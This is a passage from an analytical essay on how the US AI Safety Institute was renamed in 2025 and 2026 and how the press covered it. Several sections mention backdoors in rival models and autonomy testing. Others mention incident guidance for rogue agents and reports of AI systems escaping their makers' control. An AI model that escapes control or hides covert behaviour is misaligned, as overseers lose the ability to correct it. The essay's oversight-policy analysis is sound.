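The Commerce Department published a statement on 3 June, and Secretary Lutnick spoke about the change that evening at a Washington gala hosted by the Washington AI Network, the forum where Bouverot had explained the French choice of "Action" a year before. The network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the president as "closing" the old institute, while the department's headline used the word "Transforming".

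In the speech, Lutnick called the centre "a place where people voluntarily go" for analysis and standards. Most of what the network reported from the speech was about other parts of his pitch for the AI industry, such as getting allies to invest in data centres that American companies would run, and training electricians and cooling technicians.

ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* repeats two more remarks reported by the entertainment news site Deadline. Lutnick imagined a customer asking, "Is this a safe model?", and said the centre would be the place to find out. He then said, "we're not going to regulate it." Deadline put the remark about regulation in its headline, where it could easily sound like a regulator giving up its powers, though the US centre had never had any. The question about a safe model is more surprising, because Lutnick was explaining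 the centre's purpose with the word he had just removed from its name.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's written *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is more carefully worded. Its headline calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", which implies that the old one was neither. Yet in May 2024 the department had listed "AI safety depends on science" as one of the old centre's two core principles, and had argued in the same release that "safety fosters innovation". Both administrations claimed to favour innovation, but Biden's officials thought safety work would help it, while Lutnick's statement treats rules made in the name of security as having held it back.

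The opening sentence announces "plans to reform" an agency "formerly known as" the AI Safety Institute. Apart from the headline, the word "safety" appears nowhere else in the text. According to the next paragraph, the agency will evaluate AI systems and find "vulnerabilities and threats" in those developed "in the U.S. and abroad". American companies' models were therefore still subject to examination, which is easy to miss because so much of the statement is about foreign ones.

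Then comes the quotation that nearly every report used. It has three sentences:

- Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security". He doesn't say by whom, and he can hardly have meant the US centre, which worked with companies by voluntary agreement. He may have been thinking of Biden's limits on exporting AI chips, which his department had withdrawn in May, or of Biden's executive order, which had made companies share safety data with the government.
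- He promises that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But he hasn't mentioned any standards yet, only censorship and regulations.
- He says the centre will "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while making sure that the systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

The quotation describes standards as a burden in the middle and as a requirement at the end, and the renamed body has "Standards" in its new name. Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the next day (Carvão, 2025).

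CIO Dive and ETCentric both ended the quotation after the promise to innovators, so their readers saw the complaint about regulation without the commitment to national security standards. Their lists of the centre's tasks partly made up for this omission.

The phrase "evaluate and enhance" got little attention and probably deserved more. It means that the people who test a product are also expected to help it succeed. Khlaaf had raised a similar worry about Britain's partnership with Anthropic, but a separate team ran that partnership, whereas Lutnick gave both jobs to the same centre.

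### What the centre kept, lost and gained

The best document to compare with the U.S. Department of Commerce's list of June 2025 is a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024. It set out what the US centre should test and which agencies it should work with. The law firm Covington (2024) summarised the memorandum in enough detail to make the comparison.

| Task | October 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
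|---|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI companies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Tests before a model's release | Yes | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Tests of system autonomy | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
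| Tests for risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Guidance on misuse to harass or impersonate people | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped from the list |
| Comparing American AI with that of rival countries | Not listed | Yes | Added |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI | Not listed | Yes | Added |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | Not listed | Yes | Added |

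Some of the wording barely changed. A White House fact sheet on the memorandum, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, calls the centre the industry's "primary port of contact" in the government, while Lutnick's statement calls it the "primary point of contact". Both documents describe the tests as voluntary and unclassified, and both keep the centre inside NIST.

The lists of risks also begin with the same three items in the same order. The 2024 list, in Covington's summary, starts with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, then adds autonomy and people's rights and liberties. Lutnick's list names only the first three, but it introduces them with "such as", so the centre could add others.

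The missing autonomy tests are the most important difference. The 2024 memorandum had asked the centre to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. That is close to what Britain called loss of control. Kyle had warned about it in Munich, but neither Lutnick's statement nor the parts of his speech that reporters quoted mention it. Meyer's worry about AI "running amok" would also have been fair to raise in Washington.

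Lutnick's statement says the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, but doesn't explain the word. Officials may have left autonomy out because they considered it speculative, as MacCarthy had in February. That would be a weak reason, because autonomy is no harder to demonstrate than skill in chemistry. A tester can give a model a long task on a sealed-off computer and see how much it does without help. The statement doesn't show that the centre had stopped running such tests.

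Dropping civil rights narrowed the centre's written remit, much as removing bias did in Britain, but it may have changed little about the centre's testing. Biden left office less than three months after he signed the memorandum, so the centre had hardly any time to develop civil rights tests. The memorandum also asked for early tests of at least two advanced models to look for threats to national security, so the centre already had some responsibility for security before Trump returned.

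Lutnick's statement doesn't mention testing before release, but the centre did not give it up. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* later announced similar agreements with three more developers. Reporters in June 2025 could not have known about the later agreements, so they had reason to ask about the omission.

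The June list also omits the instructions about ideological bias, which in March had seemed to be the administration's main demand of the scientists. The word "bias" doesn't appear in either sense, though the complaint about "censorship" may be left over from those instructions. Capacity brought the subject back by connecting the renaming with Republican attacks on "woke AI". That is a reasonable account of the political mood, but it doesn't describe anything in the statement.

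### New work on rivals and regulators

Two of the added tasks concern foreign AI. The centre was to assess how American systems compare with those of "adversary" countries, how widely people use foreign systems, and who is ahead in the international competition. It was also to check adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system behave differently when someone uses them) and "other covert, malicious behavior". That last item is the closest the list comes to a search for AI systems that hide what they are doing, but it covers only other countries' AI. The test methods would presumably also work on American models.

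The remaining addition, which has little to do with testing, was that the centre would protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Among the June reports, Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) gave this the most attention. Broadband Breakfast presented it as the administration taking its hands-off approach abroad.

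The centre had worked internationally before, and not only out of concern for safety. Nextgov recalled that in 2024 the centre was talking to allies about a level playing field for companies that operate in many countries. In a May 2024 release, the Commerce Department said it wanted countries that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. That August, NIST said the centre would work closely with its British counterpart when giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Both administrations hoped to use the centre to influence rules abroad, Biden's by writing them with allies and Trump's by opposing the ones American companies disliked.

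A foreign regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous might want to rely on the centre's test results, but would have less reason to trust them if the centre was also lobbying against that regulator's rules. None of the retreat, narrowing or relabelling readings describes this change well, because the centre gained the job of limiting other governments' work on AI risks.

### One statement, two stories

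CIO Dive, a site for corporate technology managers, asked the Commerce Department how the new body differed from the old one and did not get an immediate reply. Much of the answer was in Biden's memorandum, but none of CIO Dive, FedScoop, Nextgov, MeriTalk, Capacity or Broadband Breakfast cited it or mentioned that autonomy had disappeared from the list of risks.

The Verge, NBC News and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, all led on the removal of "safety". MeriTalk's first sentence says that the new name "notably does not feature safety", but its second says Lutnick had indicated that the change would not abandon safety concerns. Lutnick's statement, which promises that systems will be "secure", doesn't quite say that, and MeriTalk seems to have replaced "secure" with the older word. Nextgov did the same when it wrote that the centre would still evaluate "system safety". Both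 outlets told readers that the government had dropped "safety" from the name but would continue safety work. That is probably the most natural way to understand the list of the centre's six tasks, but it isn't how the department put it. MeriTalk also printed all six tasks almost in full, so its readers could check the interpretation for themselves.

The Verge and FedScoop covered the same statement differently. According to ETCentric, The Verge described the new name as part of a larger effort "to accelerate the expansion of American AI companies". It noted that on his first day in office Trump had revoked Biden's order for new safety standards. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* agreed that the name signalled a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development. But it judged the body's main role to be "more or less the same", because the centre would still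 evaluate models and serve as the industry's contact in government.

Both framed the change, in Entman's sense, by adding context that was not in the statement. FedScoop also mentioned the revoked order, but it listed policies that had survived the change of president too, such as the use of federal land for data centres and the government's general approach to managing its own AI. That list made the centre look like one more thing Trump had kept, whereas mentioning the revoked order alone made it look like one more thing he had undone.

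FedScoop described the centre's duties more accurately, because it compared them with what the centre had done before. But it overstated how much had stayed the same. Its summary covers the tasks that carried over and omits resistance to foreign regulation, the duty that fits worst with "more or less the same". The Verge better explains why an administration would rename a body whose work it mostly wanted to keep.

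MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* (Whitford, 2025) stated the relabelling interpretation most plainly. It found no dramatic change in the work and attributed the new name to "Republicans’ aversion" to the word "safety", which they associate with heavy regulation. In February, almost no reporter had described Britain's change as a relabelling in their own voice. It was easier to do so in June, perhaps because Lutnick had published such a familiar-looking list. Obernolte's bill and the late draft also fit Whitford's explanation, since both suggest that politicians were more concerned about the word than about the tests.

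Nextgov called the renaming "a major change" but said that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue. It also highlighted the new international task. This was the most accurate of the short reports, although, like the others, it did not mention what had been removed from the list of risks.

Other headlines described a larger change. Capacity called the renaming a "complete overhaul", though most of the duties it listed were old. A Forbes newsletter, listed on the news aggregator Ground News under the title *Trump Says Goodbye To The AI Safety Institute*, made the renaming sound like a closure. Broadband Breakfast reported a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". The pivot to national security is a fair description if it refers to the shorter list of risks. The deregulation was happening elsewhere, in the revoked executive order and in a ten-year ban on new state AI laws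 that Congress was then considering.

CIO Dive observed at the time that the renaming had drawn far less attention than that proposal. Two industry associations welcomed the renaming. One of them, the Information Technology Industry Council, also wanted the administration and Congress to give the centre enough resources, so at least some of the companies it examines did not want it weakened.

### Carson's welcome and Carvão's warning

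In June, Brad Carson, who had called the February cuts a gift to China, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw it as a result of support from both parties. He cited the centre's attention to security flaws, model evaluation, and risks from both American and foreign systems. MacKenzie published Carson's reaction for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

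His opinion carries some weight because he had been quick to criticise the administration when he thought the centre was in danger. But he also had a reason to emphasise continuity. He went on to ask lawmakers for "sufficient resources and authority", and Republicans are easier to persuade to fund a mission they have just endorsed than one they have just abolished. He did not mention the risks that were no longer on the list.

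Carvão, by contrast, became much more critical of the change. On 4 June he wrote that the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards while "changing the emphasis from safety to secure innovation". A month later, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the change "codifies governing intent". It linked the old name to a vision of AI policy based on long-term risk and public accountability, and the new one to "accelerationism", which puts speed and competitiveness first.

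They offered three pieces of evidence. The first was a quotation from Lutnick's statement, but they printed only his complaint about regulation and his promise to innovators. They left out the sentence about national security standards, which had made the statement look contradictory to Carvão in June. The shortened version is much more consistent than his full statement.

Carvão and colleagues also cited OpenAI's March proposal to the White House to turn the centre into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. They took this to mean "speed over scrutiny". However, Biden had already made the centre the industry's main point of contact in October 2024, when its job was to test companies' models for risks ranging from chemical weapons to threats to civil liberties. A single point of contact can also be used for scrutiny, so the proposal isn't good evidence that the government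 had chosen speed.

In an earlier analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's forthcoming AI plan, nearly 94 percent of responses from civil society groups stressed the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41 percent of those from the largest technology companies supported accelerationism. This is evidence that the administration's tone was closer to the companies' wishes than to those of most groups that wrote in. It doesn't show what the centre would do, because the comments were about the plan as a whole and arrived before Lutnick's announcement.

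Their case is stronger where they compare the two words. They wrote that security is well documented and measurable but "potentially narrow", whereas safety includes long-term risks and the chance that a new model leads to catastrophe. They seem not to have realised how well the task lists support this point. Autonomy, the subject closest to their worry about catastrophe, was on Biden's list but not on Lutnick's, and they could have cited that instead of the front door.

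Carson judged the duties the centre kept, while Carvão and colleagues judged the reasons for changing its name, so they disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Both could only guess how the centre would act when its two instructions conflicted, for example if a test showed that an American company's new model was dangerous but the company was in a hurry to sell it.

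## The American centre in 2026: model testing and a third name

In 2025 it was unclear how the US centre would act if an American company rushed to sell a dangerous model. By the spring of 2026 the government believed it faced such a model in Anthropic's Mythos, which was so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Roughly 50 companies had access to a preview. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise that number to 120, according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a May 2026 column in the newsletter Platformer.

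### The May agreements

That month Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The job of reviewing them went to the US centre, the obvious choice because it already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, wrote that Trump was "quietly reviving a Biden-era idea his own officials once mocked". The column gives several examples. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an "atmosphere of fear".

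The column drew on a New York Times report by Tripp Mickle and three colleagues. Unnamed officials had told them that the administration was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, and that one option was a formal government review of new models. The Times wrote that the review could resemble one that Britain was developing, in which several public bodies would ensure that models met safety standards. At the time the UK institute could not block a release, so the officials were considering either a weaker review than the article suggested or a stronger one than Britain had.

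"Reviving" fits the proposed review better than it fits the three agreements. Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring companies to share test results, but voluntary testing was separate from that order. The centre's first two agreements continued after the president and the centre's name changed, and three more companies joined the existing arrangement in May.

The column mentions the 2025 renaming only as an aside, introduced with "by the way". Like several reports in 2025, it quotes Lutnick but omits his sentence on national security standards. Including that sentence makes testing a model that threatens computer security look much less like a change of mind.

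The objection to Anthropic's plan is harder to trace to anything Lutnick said, because the objection meant slowing the spread of an American product. Caution may not have been the only motive. The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its government customers, though the company said it did. The administration was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Meanwhile, other officials were trying to get Mythos into more government agencies.

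The columnist also took seriously the fear that the administration would use a licensing scheme to hold back models it considered "woke", or to extract favours from companies. The March 2025 instructions about "ideological bias" gave some grounds for the fear. On balance, the columnist was still willing to "settle for the administration taking [the dangers] seriously now".

### A centre without a director

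The centre took on this work while its leadership was changing. The fullest account of its year is an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, published on 8 November. ABC News ran it as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and PBS News ran it under nearly the same headline as *AP sources* (2026). Burke reported that the centre got a new director in April and that the government fired him within days.

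His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs.

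Bennet also mentioned the renaming but got its timing wrong. Bennet wrote that Fall arrived "shortly after" the government restructured the AI Safety Institute, but the restructuring had happened ten months earlier. A reader could easily think the turnover of directors resulted from the renaming.

In Congress the centre had more support. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor was Jay Obernolte, who in early 2025 had been planning a bill to rename the centre. His new bill would give it a legal basis for the first time, which a commerce secretary could not remove just by issuing a press statement.

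On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report there to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of the April firing. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

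Burke's November account is vaguer but consistent with this. Two former officials told her that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to her article, critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

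The Associated Press called the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which makes the change sound larger than it was. The centre is part of NIST, and a cabinet secretary had chosen its name and duties. It did have some distance from the people who make the president's AI policy, which it stood to lose. A government would have good reason to bring these officials closer to the president if it wanted a say in what they told the public, but little reason if it had lost interest in AI risks.

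### What the centre stopped publishing

According to the Associated Press, the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The claim goes back at least to June, when *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report that the administration had directed the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading AI models could do. Members of Congress began asking about it in August.

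Taken literally, the claim is wrong. NIST's list of the centre's publications has several later entries, which other documents help to date:

- 17 July: an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai
- 23 July: a joint assessment with the UK institute of the Chinese model Kimi K3
- 17 September: an assessment of GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai
- October: guidance on incidents involving AI agents
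- 24 November: draft guidance on measuring how much help a model gives its users

The last of these came out after Burke's article. But every model the centre assessed in this period was Chinese, and the list has no report on an American model from 2026. Later in the article, Burke claimed more narrowly that the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. That is closer to the record, although the list isn't enough to confirm a sudden halt in June, because it has no report on an American model from the months before June either. The nearest thing to one is a joint pre-release test with Britain, from when both bodies still had "Safety" in their names.

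The centre's assessments of Chinese models are substantial. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 seemed better than other open Chinese models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it, but warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The assessment also charts the best American and Chinese models over time, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Readers can learn roughly how far ahead American models are, but not what the centre found when it examined a particular American model for dangers.

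NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint publication by the British and American institutes. It appeared about ten weeks after Platformer's columnist wrote, in May, that he thought it unlikely the United States would work with Britain and other allies on a shared strategy for powerful models. One joint test falls far short of a shared strategy, and in September the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from the British for a time.

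Outsiders have also struggled to find out how the American tests work. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. In early November, however, the office of the national cyber director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The director is one of the two officials whom Lutnick had invited to help run the centre.

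Burke compared this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is a little unfair on standards, because the centre has never had the power to impose them, but it doesn't need that power to publish results.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as a replacement, and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

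Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order requires federal agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order applies "SI" to everything American law already defines as AI, including far less capable systems. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

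The order explains why the centre got a third name, and other documents narrow down when. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on the day Trump signed the order, still referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's web page on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2017, was last edited on 30 September and is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name therefore changed within about two weeks of the order. NIST's list of the centre's announcements has no entry for the change, whereas Lutnick marked the 2025 renaming with a written statement and a speech at a gala.

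The change was not limited to the centre. In mid-October, NSA (2026), the National Security Agency's announcement of the guidance on AI incidents, called one of the agency's own units the "Super Intelligence Security Center". The renaming of the centre went further than replacing "AI" with "SI", which would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation before standards. That could reflect a priority or just a search for a pronounceable acronym.

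The centre's duties did not change with its name. In late November its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, listed the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference is that the 2025 list, which the innovation policy group SSTI reproduced, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in writing voluntary standards, while the current page refers only to NIST staff. The page's web address still contains the initials of the AI Safety Institute.

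NIST also applied the new term to older work. In May 2026 it held a workshop on what to do when AI systems fail or come under attack. The slides, by Raunak and Cihon (2026), are titled *AI Incident Management*, but the report NIST published on the workshop in November is titled *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### How the press covered the third name

In June 2025 reporters treated the new name as a clue to the centre's future. Even a short trade report, CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), called the change a decision to "rebrand" the institute and then turned immediately to the work that would continue. In 2026 the headlines were about the word for the technology, and the centre's change of name was a minor consequence. Reuters used the third name on 12 October without mentioning that it was new.

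Much of the coverage was amused or sceptical. Stanciuc's article appeared under a headline that began "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology", grouping the order with Trump's other renamings. Compton (2026), in the Fox Business report *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, also treated it as a rebranding, but did not joke about it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported on the term's spread to industry, and another headline on the same story described the rebrand as "running ahead of the technology". In November, Terrill (2026) reported in the Military Times article *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate.

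These complaints were nearly the opposite of those in 2025, when critics thought the government was playing down danger by removing a word. This time they thought it was exaggerating what the machines could do. Few of the headlines suggested that the change would affect anyone's protection, which is reasonable because the order left the legal definition alone.

In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis made the main argument that the word itself mattered. He wrote that the rebranding "isn't just about nomenclature", because it drew Trump into a dispute over where AI is heading. Optimists in Silicon Valley associate superintelligence with scientific progress and prosperity, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their recent book that building it could kill everyone.

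Blazakis is right that the term has both meanings. It is an odd choice after the earlier renaming, because Republicans had disliked "safety" for suggesting fear and regulation, yet the replacement for "AI" is a word that people who fear the technology have long used for what they fear most. The president evidently heard only the flattering meaning, so his choice is weak evidence of how his government views the risks.

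Outlets also differed on whether to adopt the official language. When NIST and two other agencies published their incident guidance in October, the industrial security site ISSSource ran gHale (2026), *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. SecurityWeek covered the same document a day later in Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, where "Rogue" makes the subject much clearer than "SI" does.

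The Associated Press called the centre the "US center for AI safety" in its headline, 17 months after Lutnick had removed "safety" from the name, though the article used the full official name. Roll Call had called it an "AI security center" in June and Reuters an "AI testing agency" in October. The editors presumably wanted words that readers would recognise, which were no longer in the official names. Someone who saw only the AP headline would not learn that the government had dropped the word "safety", and might think the centre had a broader remit than its web page describes.

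### The four checks in 2026

Judged by the centre's remit, the 2026 name change was more of a relabelling than the 2025 one. Lutnick removed some duties and added others in 2025, but the remit hardly changed in 2026.

The centre's funding also suggests continuity, since it was already low under the first name. Burke reported an allocation of $10 million a year, the same figure that Araujo and colleagues gave in October 2024, when Biden was president. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers for more money and support for it. By 2026 the centre had three more companies' models to examine and a series of Chinese ones to assess, so the same sum had to cover more work. Burke mentions departures but gives no staff numbers, and the loss of two directors in four months doesn't show whether the technical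 team shrank.

The published work is the best American evidence for the retreat reading, as long as "retreat" means telling the public less about American models. It is poor evidence that officials cared less about danger. Hsiao's headline linked the reported halt to a "national security push", and governments often keep findings secret because they take them seriously. A government might also keep them secret to spare American companies embarrassment, and it is difficult to tell the two motives apart without the reports.

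The October guidance is unexpected on the narrowing reading, because it is about AI agents that get out of control, and autonomy had disappeared from the centre's list of risks in 2025. NIST wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, for organisations that train and test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.

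This was partly because events had changed. By the autumn there were alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. But the government had already asked for work on incidents in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a month after the renaming. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon quoted the plan's aim of limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail". The workshop's report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. Autonomy was missing from the list in June 2025, but reporters would have been wrong to conclude that the subject had been dropped.

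The number of developers with agreements giving the centre access to their models rose from two to five, and by September the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before the British did. The retreat reading was least accurate on this point, because it implied that early testing would lapse. None of the 2025 stories foresaw that more companies would open their models to the government while the government shared less with the public and the White House took a closer interest in the people who run the tests. In September Trump also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by the time of Burke's article his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The centre could in principle do some of that monitoring, but the agreements show only that it is allowed to examine the models. There is no public record of whether it has found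 anything dangerous in those from Google, Microsoft or xAI.

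## What the coverage had in common and where it differed

Most reporters worked from the same one or two official documents, so differences in what they knew can't fully explain why they disagreed. Five other explanations seem plausible: strong headlines, an early press release, the other news of the week, a handful of critics, and the habits of outlets that specialise in government.

### Seventeen stories

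The seventeen news stories in the table are about the 2025 renamings and came from searches of the open web. They are not a random sample, so the counts below describe only these stories. Many are from trade and technology titles, and none is from Politico, whose reporting others relied on. Eleven are mainly about Britain and only four mainly about the United States.

Axios published two of the stories. It reported the British change on 13 February, citing unnamed sources (Axios, 2025), and returned to the subject two weeks later in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). The American stories include NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* and Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* for The Verge. The table leaves out opinion pieces, such as those from the Center for AI Policy and AI Now, because they were written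 to judge the change.

| Story | Date | Headline words | Reading | People quoted | Documents relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 13 Feb 2025 | "renames" | Retreat, implied | Kyle, Vance | Kyle's advance statement |
| Meyer (Fortune) | 13 Feb 2025 | "drops AI safety focus" | Retreat headline, narrowing in the text | Kyle, Hogarth, Amodei, Vance, Birtwistle | Press release, 2023 remit |
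| The Independent (Press Association) | 14 Feb 2025 | "deeply concerned", "drops focus on bias" | Narrowing | Kyle, Sunak, Birtwistle, Dudfield | Press release, 2023 remit |
| The Stack | 14 Feb 2025 | "sharp right" | Retreat | Kyle | Press release, Anthropic agreement |
| Jackson (eWeek) | 14 Feb 2025 | "Innovation Over Safety" | Retreat headline, narrowing in the text | Kyle, Vance | Press release, 2023 launch announcement |
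| Coulter (Sifted) | 14 Feb 2025 | "drops 'safety'" | None, apart from the headline | Kyle, Amodei | Press release |
| Silicon Republic | 14 Feb 2025 | "new focus" | None | Kyle | Press release |
| Computing | Feb 2025 | "drops 'safety'" | Retreat | Kyle, Amodei | Press release |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Feb 2025 | "Rebrands" | Narrowing | Kyle, Amodei | Press release |
| Say (UKAuthority) | Feb 2025 | "becomes" | Narrowing, in a critic's words | Kyle, Hogarth, Birtwistle | Press release |
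| Computer Weekly | Feb 2025 | "renames" | None | Kyle, Hogarth, Amodei | Press release |
| Tech Brew | 20 Feb 2025 | "backing off AI safety" | Retreat | Vance, Saxena, Shleifer, Krovi, Colson | Other outlets' reports |
| Axios | 28 Feb 2025 | "Untangling", "tough" | Possible narrowing, little effect | Vance, Sestito, Sherrets | Paris declaration, Vance's speech |
| Robertson (The Verge) | June 2025 | "removes 'safety'" | Narrowing | Lutnick | Lutnick's statement, earlier draft guidelines |
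| NBC News | June 2025 | "cuts 'Safety'" | Retreat headline, unsure in the text | Lutnick, Trump, Vance | Lutnick's statement, a Reuters report |
| MeriTalk | June 2025 | "ditches safety" | Relabelling | Lutnick | Lutnick's statement |
| Nextgov | June 2025 | "rebrands" | Mostly relabelling | Lutnick | Lutnick's statement |

### Headlines and the text under them

Nine of the seventeen headlines present safety as something a government had dropped, cut or put second. (For MeriTalk, the words come from the article's web address.) Several of the stories are milder than their headlines. The gap is widest at NBC News, which wrote a few paragraphs into its story that it was "unclear whether the transformation will mean any major changes". Axios had run a story in February under the words "how AI safety is dying in government", but its opening sentence said only that an era was "shifting rapidly".

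Computing, Sifted, The Verge and NBC News all put quotation marks around "safety" in their headlines. Strictly, those headlines are true because they are about the word, but someone skimming them probably wouldn't make that distinction. Fortune used no quotation marks, so its phrase "drops AI safety focus" was a claim about the institute's work, and it was partly wrong.

Other stories are harsher than their headlines. Infosecurity Magazine declared AI safety dead in a subheading, under a headline that mentioned only a rebrand and a change of strategy. Say's headline for UKAuthority is neutral, but the article ends with Birtwistle calling the change "out of step with what the public wants and expects". In Computing and The Stack, the text is as severe as the headline. The view that the change was a retreat was therefore present in the reporting itself, though strong headlines made it more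 visible.

### What the early release left out

Meyer's story in Fortune, which appeared before Kyle spoke in Munich, gives the strongest reason to blame the advance release. Meyer guessed that the institute had stopped focusing on loss of control. Axios also had material early. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" and promised to concentrate on "the most serious risks", but the only specific concern Axios quoted was national security.

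Later stories missed the same point, so timing can't be the whole explanation. Jackson wrote on the day of the speech and still relied on the press release. By 28 February reporters could also read Kyle's letter and his statement to Parliament, which both warned of risks from the models themselves. Axios published an article that day on what "safety" might mean. It covered biased decisions, deepfakes and self-driving cars that fail to stop at red lights, but not AI systems that escape human control.

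At least one writer had an answer on the first day, 14 February, to much the same question Meyer had put to Hogarth for Fortune. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, quoted Hogarth as saying that "it's not just bad actors" who might threaten security. He added that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". The document most reporters were using did not include this information.

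Ministers kept to this position. When asked how the government defined loss of control, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March 2026 that AI models might behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways" and pointed to the institute's research, according to the text on the website Parallel Parliament.

The advance release explains little about the American coverage. NBC News and Nextgov both had Lutnick's written statement, which was fuller than the reported parts of his speech, but they gave readers different impressions of how much would change.

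### Paris as a motive

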